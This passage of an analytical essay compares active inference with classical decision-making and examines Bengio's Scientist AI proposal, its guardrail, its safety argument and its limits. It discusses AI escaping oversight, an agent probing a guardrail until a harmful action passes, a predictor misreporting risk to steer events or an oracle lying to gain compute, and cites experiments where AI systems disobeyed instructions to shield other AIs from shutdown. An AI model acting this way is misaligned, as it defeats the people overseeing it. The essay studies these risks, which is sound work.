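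The agent scores fixed sequences of actions. It has an even chance of finding the reward whether it visits the cue or waits at the centre before entering the left arm. Neither the cue nor the centre gives a reward, so the two sequences have the same expected surprise. But the cue shows which of the two equally likely arms holds the reward, so the sequence that visits it scores better by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. After reading the cue, the agent scores its options again and most favours the arm with the reward.

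A classical agent would also visit the cue, but it would do so because the rule "read the cue, then enter the arm it shows" leads to the reward 98 percent of the time. A fixed sequence of actions can't express that rule. The information term compensates for this without requiring the agent to work out how it will use what it learns, so Levine calls it a substitute for planning that requires less computation.

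The substitute can also be misleading. The imperfect forecast that put the chance of rain at either 25 or 45 percent was worth nothing to Anna, because she would carry her umbrella in both cases. But it still contains about 0.017 nats of information about the weather, so an active predictor with Anna's goal would give up to 0.017 units of utility to see it.

The designer also has to choose the exchange rate between utility and information. Doubling all of Anna's utilities leaves a classical agent's decisions unchanged, but it halves the weight of information relative to utility in an active predictor's decisions. Yudkowsky's complaint about equations that add prediction and planning is therefore partly justified. The sum makes sense because both terms are in nats, but the mathematics doesn't require a nat of information to be worth one unit of Anna's comfort.

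### Matching a goal or maximising it

There is another way to write expected free energy. The entropy H of a distribution is the average surprise of someone who expects that very distribution. The information an observation brings is the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew the state:

I(z; x) = H(x) − H(x given z)

Let Q be the distribution of observations that the agent predicts under a policy. For a single time step, the expected surprise minus H(x) is

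Σ Q(x) × log [Q(x) / g(x)] = KL(Q‖g)

so that

G(π) = KL(Q‖g) + H(x given z)

Van Oostrum and his co-authors prove that the two forms are equal. Researchers call the KL divergence "risk" and the remaining entropy "ambiguity". A thermometer that gives different readings at the same temperature has high ambiguity.

Leaving out parts of the formula gives several older methods. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) identifies the risk term with KL control, a technique from engineering, and treats Bayesian decision theory as a special case. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an agent with no preferences only seeks information.

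Expected surprise and KL divergence can rank an agent's options differently when used as measures of success. Suppose g gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, and the agent can choose between two heaters. One gives warmth with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.99.

| Chance of warmth | Expected surprise | KL divergence from g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |
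| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

An agent that minimises expected surprise chooses the more reliable heater, because warmth is always less surprising than cold. If it minimises the KL divergence instead, it chooses the less reliable heater, which matches g exactly. The divergence is lowest when the agent is warm 90 percent of the time, so being warm 99 percent of the time counts as worse.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) calls these an evidence objective and a divergence objective, and shows that they differ by the entropy of the predicted observations. Here the entropy is 0.33 for the first heater and 0.06 for the second. An evidence objective penalises this entropy, while a divergence objective rewards it, so the agent keeps a wide range of futures open and explores.

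Expected free energy can favour either heater, depending on what is uncertain. If the room is either warm or cold and the agent can feel exactly which, there is no ambiguity, so the score equals the KL divergence and the agent picks the worse heater. That heater's outcome is harder to predict, so the agent learns more from feeling the temperature. If the agent already knows the state of the room but its sensation of warmth varies at random, it has nothing to learn, so the score equals the expected surprise and the agent picks the better heater.

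Even then, the agent may not choose the better heater. In van Oostrum's version, it picks at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−G). If the heaters score 0.13 and 0.33, it picks the better one with a probability of only 0.55.

A designer can avoid the worst of this by making the goal distribution sharper. If g gives warmth a probability of 0.999, the KL divergence is 0.37 for the less reliable heater and 0.01 for the more reliable one, so the more reliable heater is better by both measures. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) uses a goal distribution with a parameter, β, that controls how sharply the probability is concentrated on the most rewarding states. But the probability of warmth in g is then a setting that the designer adjusts until the agent behaves well, and it no longer describes how often anyone wants to be warm.

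### One quantity or two

Much of active inference's appeal comes from the idea that perception and action both minimise free energy. The argument is that an agent lowers its free energy now by changing its beliefs, so it should choose actions that will lower its free energy later. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) followed this reasoning in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and got a different formula from the expected free energy that active inference uses.

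"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" keeps the terms of variational free energy, makes them depend on a policy, and averages over the observations the agent expects. The paper calls the result the free energy of the future. Information gain has the opposite sign in this quantity from the one it has in expected free energy, so an agent that minimised it would pursue its goals while learning as little as possible. The paper recovers expected free energy by subtracting the information gain, which means that the agent's curiosity comes from a term added by hand.

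A second difference is that variational free energy is never lower than the agent's surprise, so reducing it limits how large the surprise can be, whereas expected free energy is normally lower than the expected surprise. An agent can also reduce its expected free energy by learning more, without getting any closer to its goal. The quantity that Millidge and his colleagues derived is never lower than the expected surprise, so reducing it does limit that surprise. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, which defends the wider theory, agrees that expected free energy is not a bound on expected surprise.

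This weakens the argument that an agent must choose actions by expected free energy because it already minimises free energy when it perceives. Expected free energy can still be a reasonable rule for choosing actions, since curiosity is often useful. Millidge and his colleagues propose starting instead from the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. Their agent keeps two models, an accurate one for forecasting and a copy biased towards its preferences. This repairs the mathematics by bringing back something close to the classical separation of beliefs and goals.

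### Soft goals, hard goals and goal shaping

Researchers have paid little attention to how a designer should choose the goal distribution. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested four ways of choosing it. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner, with no obstacles. The agents could see where they were but had to learn where each move would take them. Each episode lasted five time steps, enough for four moves. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, only the six made up of two moves down and two to the right reach the goal.

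The goals varied in two ways. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spreads it out, putting more on squares closer to the target. With goal shaping, the agent has a different goal distribution at each time step, which marks out a route. Without it, the agent has the same final goal at every step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

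| Goal | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | every agent succeeded from episode 8 onwards | on the target square 14.2 percent of the time |
| Soft | slower, with occasional failures even late in training | on the target square 15 percent of the time |

An unshaped agent can score at most 20 percent, because it can reach the target only on the last of the five steps. Both unshaped groups improved at first, did much worse around episode 50, and then recovered to a success rate of at least 60 percent in most episodes. They also learned more about the grid. The agents with a marked route kept to it, while the unshaped agents found all six routes, which might help them if one were blocked, though the experiment did not test this.

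The unshaped agents often gave a better score to sequences that fail than to sequences that work. To see how this can happen, suppose the goal distribution gives the target square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent that knows a working route expects to be on the wrong square for three steps, at a KL divergence of 4.61 each, and on the target for the last, at 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If it does not know where an untried sequence leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine squares. The divergence is then 1.91 at each step, or 7.6 in total, so the untried sequence gets a much better score.

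This happens because a flat distribution is closer to a sharp peak than another sharp peak in the wrong place is. Using expected surprise would avoid this mistake, because it is 13.9 for the known route and 16.4 for the untried one. This is the same problem as with the two heaters, except that the cause is ignorance rather than an unreliable heater.

The agents did as well as they did partly because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that began with it, rather than following the single best-scoring sequence. Moves down or to the right usually had the highest totals. The preference for untried sequences also helped, because it led the agents to find out where those sequences went. An agent can soon correct such mistakes in a grid this small and predictable. The result is more a warning about the formula than an estimate of how often larger systems would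 fail.

### Goal-models and steering

Goal shaping works when the designer knows the route, but for many goals, nobody can specify the route in advance or score every possible outcome. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) gives such cases as a reason to replace utility functions with goal-models, which are the same type of thing as world-models but represent how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo draws on the same theory of the brain as active inference, but he calls his proposal inchoate and says he doesn't really know what a world-model is.

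Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, so in practice it tends to depend on simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect with a great cathedral in mind has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together. But she might struggle to say how far some other cathedral falls short of it, or what chance of one she would trade for what chance of another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask her. She keeps making whatever changes bring the building closer to her ideal.

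Ngo connects this to a distinction in Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*. In selection, a process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep only the best, as a program does when it searches for a good design. In control, a process has only one path, and every step affects the result. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try several routes and keep the one that hits, so it reads its sensors and adjusts its course as it flies. It may do this with fixed formulas and no search at all.

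Search and control often occur together. A chess program has to play one game and can't take back a move, so it is a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski points out that such a search can only be as good as the model it uses, while the controller's success depends on what actually happens. The distinction between search and control is separate from the disagreement about prediction, because both processes can use world-models and have goals.

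Ngo thinks steering suits an agent that is already near its goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course by making corrections, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer and has to choose the plan most likely to work. This seems to put selection before steering, but Ngo suggests that people select plans that fit their idea of who they are, and that keeping this idea true is itself a kind of steering. A reader asked where such identities come from. The reply was that new identities fit older ones, going back to what the brain's chemistry once rewarded.

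Another reader objected that the student's choice is already control in Demski's sense, because the student will have only one career and must get it right without trying several. If so, Ngo's examples show that choosing a plan from far away takes more forecasting, but not that it is a different kind of optimisation.

Goal-models describe well how people work towards something they can picture but not score. They are less useful when the agent has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose the architect can build a taller spire that would bring the cathedral closer to her ideal but has a one in five chance of collapsing. Her picture of the finished building isn't enough to decide whether she should build it. She also needs some measure of how bad a ruin would be compared with a lower spire, which a utility function provides. Ngo sees it as an advantage of goal-models that an agent can move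 "towards" a goal, but the example of the two heaters shows that which action moves it towards the goal can depend on how it measures distance.

### The dark room

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Since people and animals don't do this, critics have long argued that minimising surprise can't explain their behaviour. Defenders usually answer that the agent measures surprise against its goal distribution, and that it also values information.

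The formula shows that giving the agent a goal matters more than adding the information term. If the agent has no goal of its own and uses its own predictions in place of g, its expected surprise is the entropy of those predictions. This is zero in the dark room, so the objection holds. When the information term is added, the KL divergence is zero because the agent is comparing its predictions with themselves, and only the ambiguity remains. The ambiguity is zero in the dark room, but also anywhere else that the state of the world completely determines what the agent sees. The information term therefore removes the dark room's advantage without giving the agent a reason to leave.

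If the goal distribution g makes food and company likely, then hunger and solitude are surprising under g, even if the agent can predict them. In Kulveit's account, the brain contains "fixed priors", such as an expectation of normal body temperature that never changes in response to evidence. A cold animal can't come to expect the cold, so it has to warm itself up. Without such priors, Kulveit says, the system would explore a little and otherwise make its surroundings more predictable.

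This answers the objection well, but it requires evolution or a designer to supply the content of g, because the drive to predict well does not. Torresan and colleagues similarly argue that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from minimising free energy alone.

### Thermostats

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the theory makes simple things harder to understand. His example is a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room gets cold. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes then asks what would happen if the switch were sticky, if the heater could come on only once an hour, or if it came on only when two thermostats both called for heat.

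These questions are easy to answer if we think of the thermostat as a controller. A sticky switch makes the temperature swing more widely. If two thermostats must agree before the heater comes on, it comes on only when the room is colder than the lower setting. Thinking in terms of predictions probably wouldn't help anyone reach these answers, and Byrnes, who once designed a complicated control system, says it would not have helped him.

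He also worries that this use of the word "prediction" is too broad. A weather computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, and a thermostat does not. If both of them predict, the word no longer identifies what is special about the human cortex, which can build detailed models of the world and use them to plan.

Byrnes mainly criticises the free energy principle, Friston's more general claim that every system that maintains itself can be described as minimising free energy. He regards it as a tautology, as he says its supporters do, and asks whether it is useful. A reader replied that the same complaints would apply to Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of motion that physicists find indispensable. Byrnes answered that physicists keep encountering Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems, while he had yet to see a claim about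 how the brain works that was easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it. Another reader defended active inference as a separate theory of agents that, unlike the principle, could be false.

The thermostat is therefore a stronger objection to the general principle than to the active predictor in Levine's comparison, which has a world-model and forecasts with it. Byrnes has a different argument that applies to both. The outcome shows what a failed forecast should have been, but nothing shows which action would have succeeded when one fails. Learning to predict and learning to act therefore need at least partly different methods, even if one equation covers both.

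An agent with a good world-model can narrow this gap by using the model to predict what another action would have done. But the agent still can't check that prediction, because it didn't take that action.

### Whether the goal distribution is just a goal

Critics can also say that g is a goal under another name, and they are right by the test of direction of fit. Anscombe's shopper changes his basket when it doesn't match his list, and an active predictor changes the world when its observations don't match g. A fixed prior about body temperature doesn't behave like a belief, because no amount of cold can alter it.

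Researchers who build these systems often describe the goal as a kind of utility or reward. *EcoNet* (2025), which describes a controller for household energy, labels the goal term in its equation "expected utility". Torresan and his colleagues consider choosing a goal distribution to be effectively the same task as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, and add that soft goals correspond to frequent rewards and hard goals to rare ones. A badly chosen goal distribution will therefore cause the same problems as a badly chosen reward function.

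Filan raised a related difficulty with Kulveit's example of the cup of tea. He asked why an agent that predicts it will see a cup in its hand doesn't just look at a nearby picture of a cup. Kulveit says the brain takes as given the future in which he is holding the cup, and works out the most likely position of his muscles. This only works if the predicted future includes the weight and warmth of a real cup as well as the sight of one. A designer could instead define the goal over states of the world, as Torresan and colleagues did, but the agent would then treat the goal as met whenever it believed the state had come about, even if it was wrong.

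A defender of active inference can accept all this without denying that agents have goals. They can claim more modestly that beliefs and goals take the same mathematical form, and that brains may use similar circuits for both. Kulveit gives an example in which the two are harder to tell apart. Over the years, a person learns that she wears a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside, just as she would learn any other regularity, by observing what happens. Once she confidently expects to be wearing a sweater when she goes out, Kulveit suggests, the expectation itself leads her to pick one up, and so functions as a goal.

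## The view that AI should predict and leave the decision to others

In Kulveit's sweater example, an expectation can function as a goal because the person who has it can act on it. A weather service cannot make it rain, and it leaves Anna and Ben to decide whether to carry umbrellas. Some researchers want to build powerful AI this way. One system would only predict, and people, or programs simple enough for people to inspect, would make the decisions.

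### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something close to this in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that displaying a plan gives little protection when the plan is too complicated for a person to check. A program that searches an enormous number of plans for the highest-scoring one also depends on somebody choosing the right score.

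Even Google Maps has a goal, because it ranks routes by travel time. A pure predictor would give the expected travel time for any route the driver asked about, without ranking the routes.

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would soon become agents. A system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than one that acts immediately, so competing companies will prefer agents. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth the time.

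### The Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and his co-workers described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025, Nolan reported in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* that Bengio was launching a non-profit, LawZero, to develop "honest" AI.

Bengio thinks language models acquire unwanted goals in two stages of training. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, which expresses human drives such as self-preservation, and then reward them for answers that people like or for completing tasks. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the resulting model to an actor. He wants to train an AI that is more like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

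The predictor in this design answers one kind of query: how probable is statement y, given statement x? A statement can be in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, as long as it is true or false. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior

P(y given x and D)

where D is a fixed set of training data. The calculation starts from a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions as AIXI does, and gives more weight to the models that explain D well. Nobody can carry it out exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the network honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and never on what the answers would bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

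Before training, a process called contextualisation puts the data into two grammatical forms. It states direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs as facts. It turns nearly everything else into a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes a statement that the society wrote this in 2025. An utterance that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", becomes the true statement that somebody said it.

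The predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. Whenever the data contain "somebody claimed X", it must include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation and give it a probability. A component called the Explainer proposes other possible parts, such as the speaker's motives. This gives the predictor practice with factual statements in subjects like psychology, where most of the evidence is what people say. Users can then ask whether X is true rather than what a person would probably say about it.

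Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.2 that a company's pill lowers blood pressure, and the company then claims that it does. The company would make this claim with probability 0.9 if the pill works and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the claim raises the probability only to 0.27. An independent laboratory then reports the same effect, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the pill works and 0.1 if it doesn't. This raises the probability to 0.75. A hundred copies of the company's press release would hardly change the probability, because the copies are about equally likely whether or not the pill works. A base model trained on the copies, however, would learn that the claim is common in text.

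### No reward for consequences

Earlier researchers had studied "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and mostly looked for ways to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said these researchers had assumed that an oracle would learn by being rewarded for accurate future predictions. Such an oracle might lie now to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

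The Scientist AI's training therefore has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that engineers may not reward a predictor, or choose between two versions of it, because of what its answers would cause. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of releasing its own answers. Engineers may record what an answer led to and include it as ordinary data in a later training run, but never in the current one.

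Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. Before a fair coin is tossed, heads and tails are equally likely, so swapping them throughout should not change how training treats a predictor. A training process that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would fail this test. They admit that the condition is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

A business may also find it hard to avoid selecting predictors by the consequences of their forecasts. If a company withdraws one version because customers disliked the results of its forecasts, and keeps another, it has made such a selection, even if the training program never received the complaints.

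Any agency the system needs comes from a scaffold, an ordinary program that people can audit and that runs around the predictor. When a user asks a question, the scaffold sends it to the predictor, then sends a second query about the harm that releasing the answer might cause. A rule in the scaffold, called a guardrail, withholds the answer if the predicted harm is too high. The same guardrail could check the actions of other companies' AI agents.

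### Predictors without goals

*FAQ*, an online essay about "goal agnosticism", makes a similar claim for a wider class of systems, including language models. It defines a goal-agnostic system as one that has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and whose behaviour, when randomly sampled, is very unlikely to be that of a dangerous agent. At most, such a system can be said to care about giving the right output for each input. It can win at chess by predicting a strong player's moves, without wanting to win.

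The essay illustrates the definition with a machine that has a two-position switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to produce the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, since what it pursues depends on the switch, but nobody would call it safe. A language model's input works like a switch with many more positions. The essay uses a hypothetical 10^500 positions, only one of which makes the machine pursue the worst outcomes.

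This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about deliberate misuse, because people don't set the switch at random. The essay accepts that a strong predictor will produce disastrous plans if somebody conditions it to predict only disastrous plans. But it argues that someone has to make the predictor do harm, whereas a powerful agent with a badly specified goal would do harm by default.

Bengio would say that today's base models have goals, because he thinks a model that imitates people takes on their drives. He cites experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. This looks to him like human loyalty, since it is unclear what reward the systems could have gained. But advanced models have usually been through both stages of training, so one cannot tell from such behaviour which stage produced it.

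### The 2026 safety argument

Even if the ideal posterior has no goals, training could accidentally produce a network that misreports risks in a way that steers events. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely. For a harmful event, such as the AI escaping human oversight, they compare releasing answers through the guardrail with never releasing any. They count a predictor as dangerous if releasing answers raises the log-odds of the event (log[p / (1 − p)], where p is its probability) by more than a limit the designers set.

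The argument's first premise is that serious harm requires coordination. The paper considers only harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. For example, to help an AI escape, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many separate queries, and those errors would have to work together to make the escape possible.

The second premise is that dangerous predictors are rare among predictors of similar accuracy. Each network's training loss measures how far its predictions are from the ideal posterior, and the authors group networks with nearly equal losses into bands. R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, measured under the distribution used to randomly initialize training.

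The authors illustrate how small R might be with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives a similar estimate for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, a random player has a 10^(−200) chance of finding a winning sequence.

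Go programs win because their training rewards winning. The third premise is that nothing comparable in this training favours dangerous networks. Training may raise the dangerous fraction of a band above its level among the random starting networks, but by no more than a factor C. The authors expect C to be small because the training signal contains nothing about consequences and so does not steer training towards dangerous networks.

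The theorem follows in one step. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C × R, so

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The authors acknowledge that this follows from the premises by simple algebra, and that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

The second premise seems the most doubtful. The chatbot calculation treats the errors as independent. The theorem does not assume this, and it is unlikely to be true of a neural network, where the same internal features influence many answers. If one network in 1,000 generally failed to recognize slow psychological harm, it could make all 10,000 errors for that reason, and R would be about one in 1,000. The paper allows for this possibility, noting that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along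 directions in which a network can vary widely without changing its loss.

Intuitions about random networks don't settle whether the premise holds either. It has to hold in every band, including those of very accurate predictors, which random starting points almost never reach, so it isn't enough that an untrained network couldn't carry out a plot. The paper suggests searching for dangerous networks within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the premise, but finding none would not prove it.

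A weaker result holds even without the third premise. With enough computation, the network approaches the ideal posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as the ideal one. This does not rule out the network being dangerous before that point. Both results assume that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail.

### What the argument leaves out

LawZero released the statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) with the safety argument. The statement describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor. For example, a poisoner could use an accurate account of how a poison works if the guardrail let it through.

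The argument also does not cover errors that result from missing evidence. The definition of danger uses the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, which depends on the training data. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, even the ideal predictor may rate it as safe, and a network that gives the same estimate will not count as dangerous.

The paper also does not establish that agents built on the predictor, or several interacting predictors, would be safe. It only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it represents internally. Bengio argues that with enough data and computation, people could trust the predictor when it confidently labels a statement true or false, though it might answer "unknown" about something it had worked out. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he mentioned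 the risk that the meaning of the hidden statements would drift. The predictor might then use "this action is safe" in a different sense from the one people intend.

### Where a goal comes back

Suppose an AI agent proposes to install an update on a hospital's computers, and the predictor gives a 3 percent chance that the update will make patient records unavailable. Given the same forecast, a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold blocks the update, while one with a 10 percent threshold allows it.

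The threshold depends on how bad the harm would be. If blocking the update costs 1 unit, the cost-loss model gives a threshold of 1 percent for a hospital that would lose 100 units without its records, and 10 percent for one that would lose 10.

| Threshold | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected loss at 3 percent risk | Cost of blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 3 | 1 | block |
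| 10 percent | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | allow |

Bengio and colleagues also leave it to people to define harm, for example to decide whether losing the records for ten minutes counts. They say that a definition good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human wishes. They think a rougher definition will do here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. If the wording is ambiguous, the predictor spreads its probability over the possible meanings, which should make the guardrail more cautious.

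Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail makes "an agentic choice" with the single goal of avoiding dangerous actions, and that society should set the threshold. The guarded system therefore has the classical structure, in which forecasts are used to choose actions that serve a goal. The new feature is that the goal is in a rule that people can read and change, instead of inside a trained network.

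Even the scale on which the guardrail measures risk involves a judgment of value. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, it would make these decisions:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | withhold |
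| 1 percent | 3 percent | 1.12 | withhold |
| 50 percent | 70 percent | 0.85 | release |

The answer that adds 20 percentage points of risk is accepted, while one that adds two chances in a million is rejected. The paper treats all probabilities below a small threshold as equal, which could remove the first case but not the third. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed would probably want a different scale.

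A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk either. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9 percent risk of causing harm, a 1 percent limit allows all of them, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 60 percent. The authors recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be wrong if the answer were a warning that two medicines are dangerous together.

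### Usefulness and agents

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised several objections. The most basic, which came from Gwern, was that companies want agents, and a system that only assigns probabilities won't replace them. Bengio's short-term answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail for existing agents. Wiblin understood that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself, and he thought that even a less intelligent monitor might help if it were trained differently.

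Bengio's longer-term answer is to turn the predictor into an agent. The scaffold could use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action with a high probability. Wiblin pointed out that people had once criticized the plan because the predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now presents this as the next step and believes the same kind of mathematics can provide similar guarantees.

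However, an agent may find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent. An agent that tries 5,000 harmful actions has a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio would use a single network to choose actions and estimate harm, and train it to avoid choosing actions for which its harm estimates are unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, and the guardrail would reject actions when that uncertainty was high. The guardrail could still pass a harmful action if the network wrongly estimated low harm with low uncertainty.

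The extension also makes the third premise of the safety argument harder to defend, because that premise relies on training that never selects for consequences. An agent has to choose actions for their consequences, so its designers need another reason to think that training won't favour dangerous networks. Bengio says that serious harm requires departures from the ideal posterior, which the training objective would penalise. The July 2026 paper does not prove this for agents and leaves their safety to future work.

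Wiblin also raised the concern that a system that cannot experiment will learn less than one that can. Bengio treats making the best prediction from existing data and choosing which data to collect next as separate tasks. A good predictor can estimate how much information an experiment would provide, as active inference does, and the guardrail can reject experiments that might hurt people. For practical skills such as using a website, he would train the predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened. Choosing experiments still makes the whole system an agent, so this reply depends on the extension.

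### Cost, timing and generalisation

Wiblin estimated that using a Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would have to train two equally capable models. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thinks a specialised guardrail needs less computation than a full agent. He expects a full agent to cost billions of dollars, because it would have to match the largest existing models. When Wiblin recorded the interview on 16 April 2026, LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more.

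The work might also come too late. Wiblin said many safety researchers reason that if simple fixes to current systems could reduce the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, a perfect method that came afterwards could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that the two kinds of work are compatible and that even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is unacceptable to him. That is a good reason for society to fund both, but a researcher who can work on only one needs another way to choose.

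Adoption is a further obstacle. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that the guardrail will work only if the companies that build and use agents install it. Bengio expects the Scientist AI to reason better than current models because it looks for causal explanations that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in it if that were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

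It is harder to judge whether the training assumptions hold. Most of the verified facts in the data would come from mathematics, programming and science, while many questions about harm concern people and politics. Bengio expects the idea of a factual statement to carry over to these questions, because explanations based on what is really going on predict people's statements better than explanations based on other statements. If it doesn't carry over well, he expects the predictor to give uncertain answers instead of confident false ones. That would be safer, but a guardrail that assigned a 30 percent chance of harm to every business email would block them all, and its owner would soon switch it off.

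### How much LawZero has built

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It specifies contextualisation as a list of requirements but gives no finished method for meeting them. It also leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. These tests include checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of the same statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X".

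In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero plans to run. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable numbers from scratch, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI's objective. This is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply, because they require training from scratch.

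LawZero has already had difficulty with the second kind. Bengio said that most of the openly available models it tried scored worse on standard tests after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that honesty had made the model less capable, and LawZero will need other ways to measure any loss of capability.

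## Whether a predictive model can act by assuming success

The Scientist AI needs a separate rule to turn its forecasts into decisions, but designers can also get decisions directly from a predictive model. They train the model on records of agents' actions and the outcomes, have it predict the next action on the assumption that the agent succeeded, and carry out that action.

### Asking what successful agents did

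Researchers call this approach planning as inference, or control as inference, because it uses Bayes' rule to work back from a result to an action, much as a doctor works back from a symptom to a disease. If p(a) is the probability that the model gives to action a before it is told the result, then

p(a given success) = p(a) × P(success given a) / P(success)

The best-known system of this kind is the decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace the idea to two 2019 proposals, one by Jürgen Schmidhuber and one by Aviral Kumar's group. A transformer is the type of neural network used in language models. Chen's group trained one on recorded behaviour, such as games played by other programs, to predict each action from the situation so far and the total reward the player went on to collect. To make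 the network play, a user enters a high total and carries out the predicted moves. The method worked about as well as standard methods on the usual tests, although the network never estimated how good any action was. Other researchers soon found that a simple two-layer network did as well on most tasks.

Conditioning on success can preserve bad habits. Suppose past agents chose action A 90 percent of the time and succeeded with it half the time. They chose B the other 10 percent of the time and succeeded with it 90 percent of the time. In 100 attempts, A produced 45 successes and B produced 9, so a model conditioned on success picks A with probability 45/54, or about 83 percent. The model succeeds about 57 percent of the time, only slightly more than the past agents' 54 percent. Always choosing B would succeed 90 percent of the time.

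The model's forecasts are all correct. Most successful agents did choose A, because most agents chose A. But an action can be the most common one among successful agents without being the one most likely to succeed.

### The strength of the goal

A designer can correct for habit by giving the goal more weight. Let r(a) be the expected reward from action a, and let the agent choose the policy π that maximises

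J(π) = Σ π(a) × r(a) − β × KL(π‖p)

The first term is the policy's expected reward. The second is a penalty for departing from p, the model's prediction of what agents usually do, and β sets the size of the penalty. (Expected free energy also contains a KL divergence, but it compares predicted observations with a goal distribution.)

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = p(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

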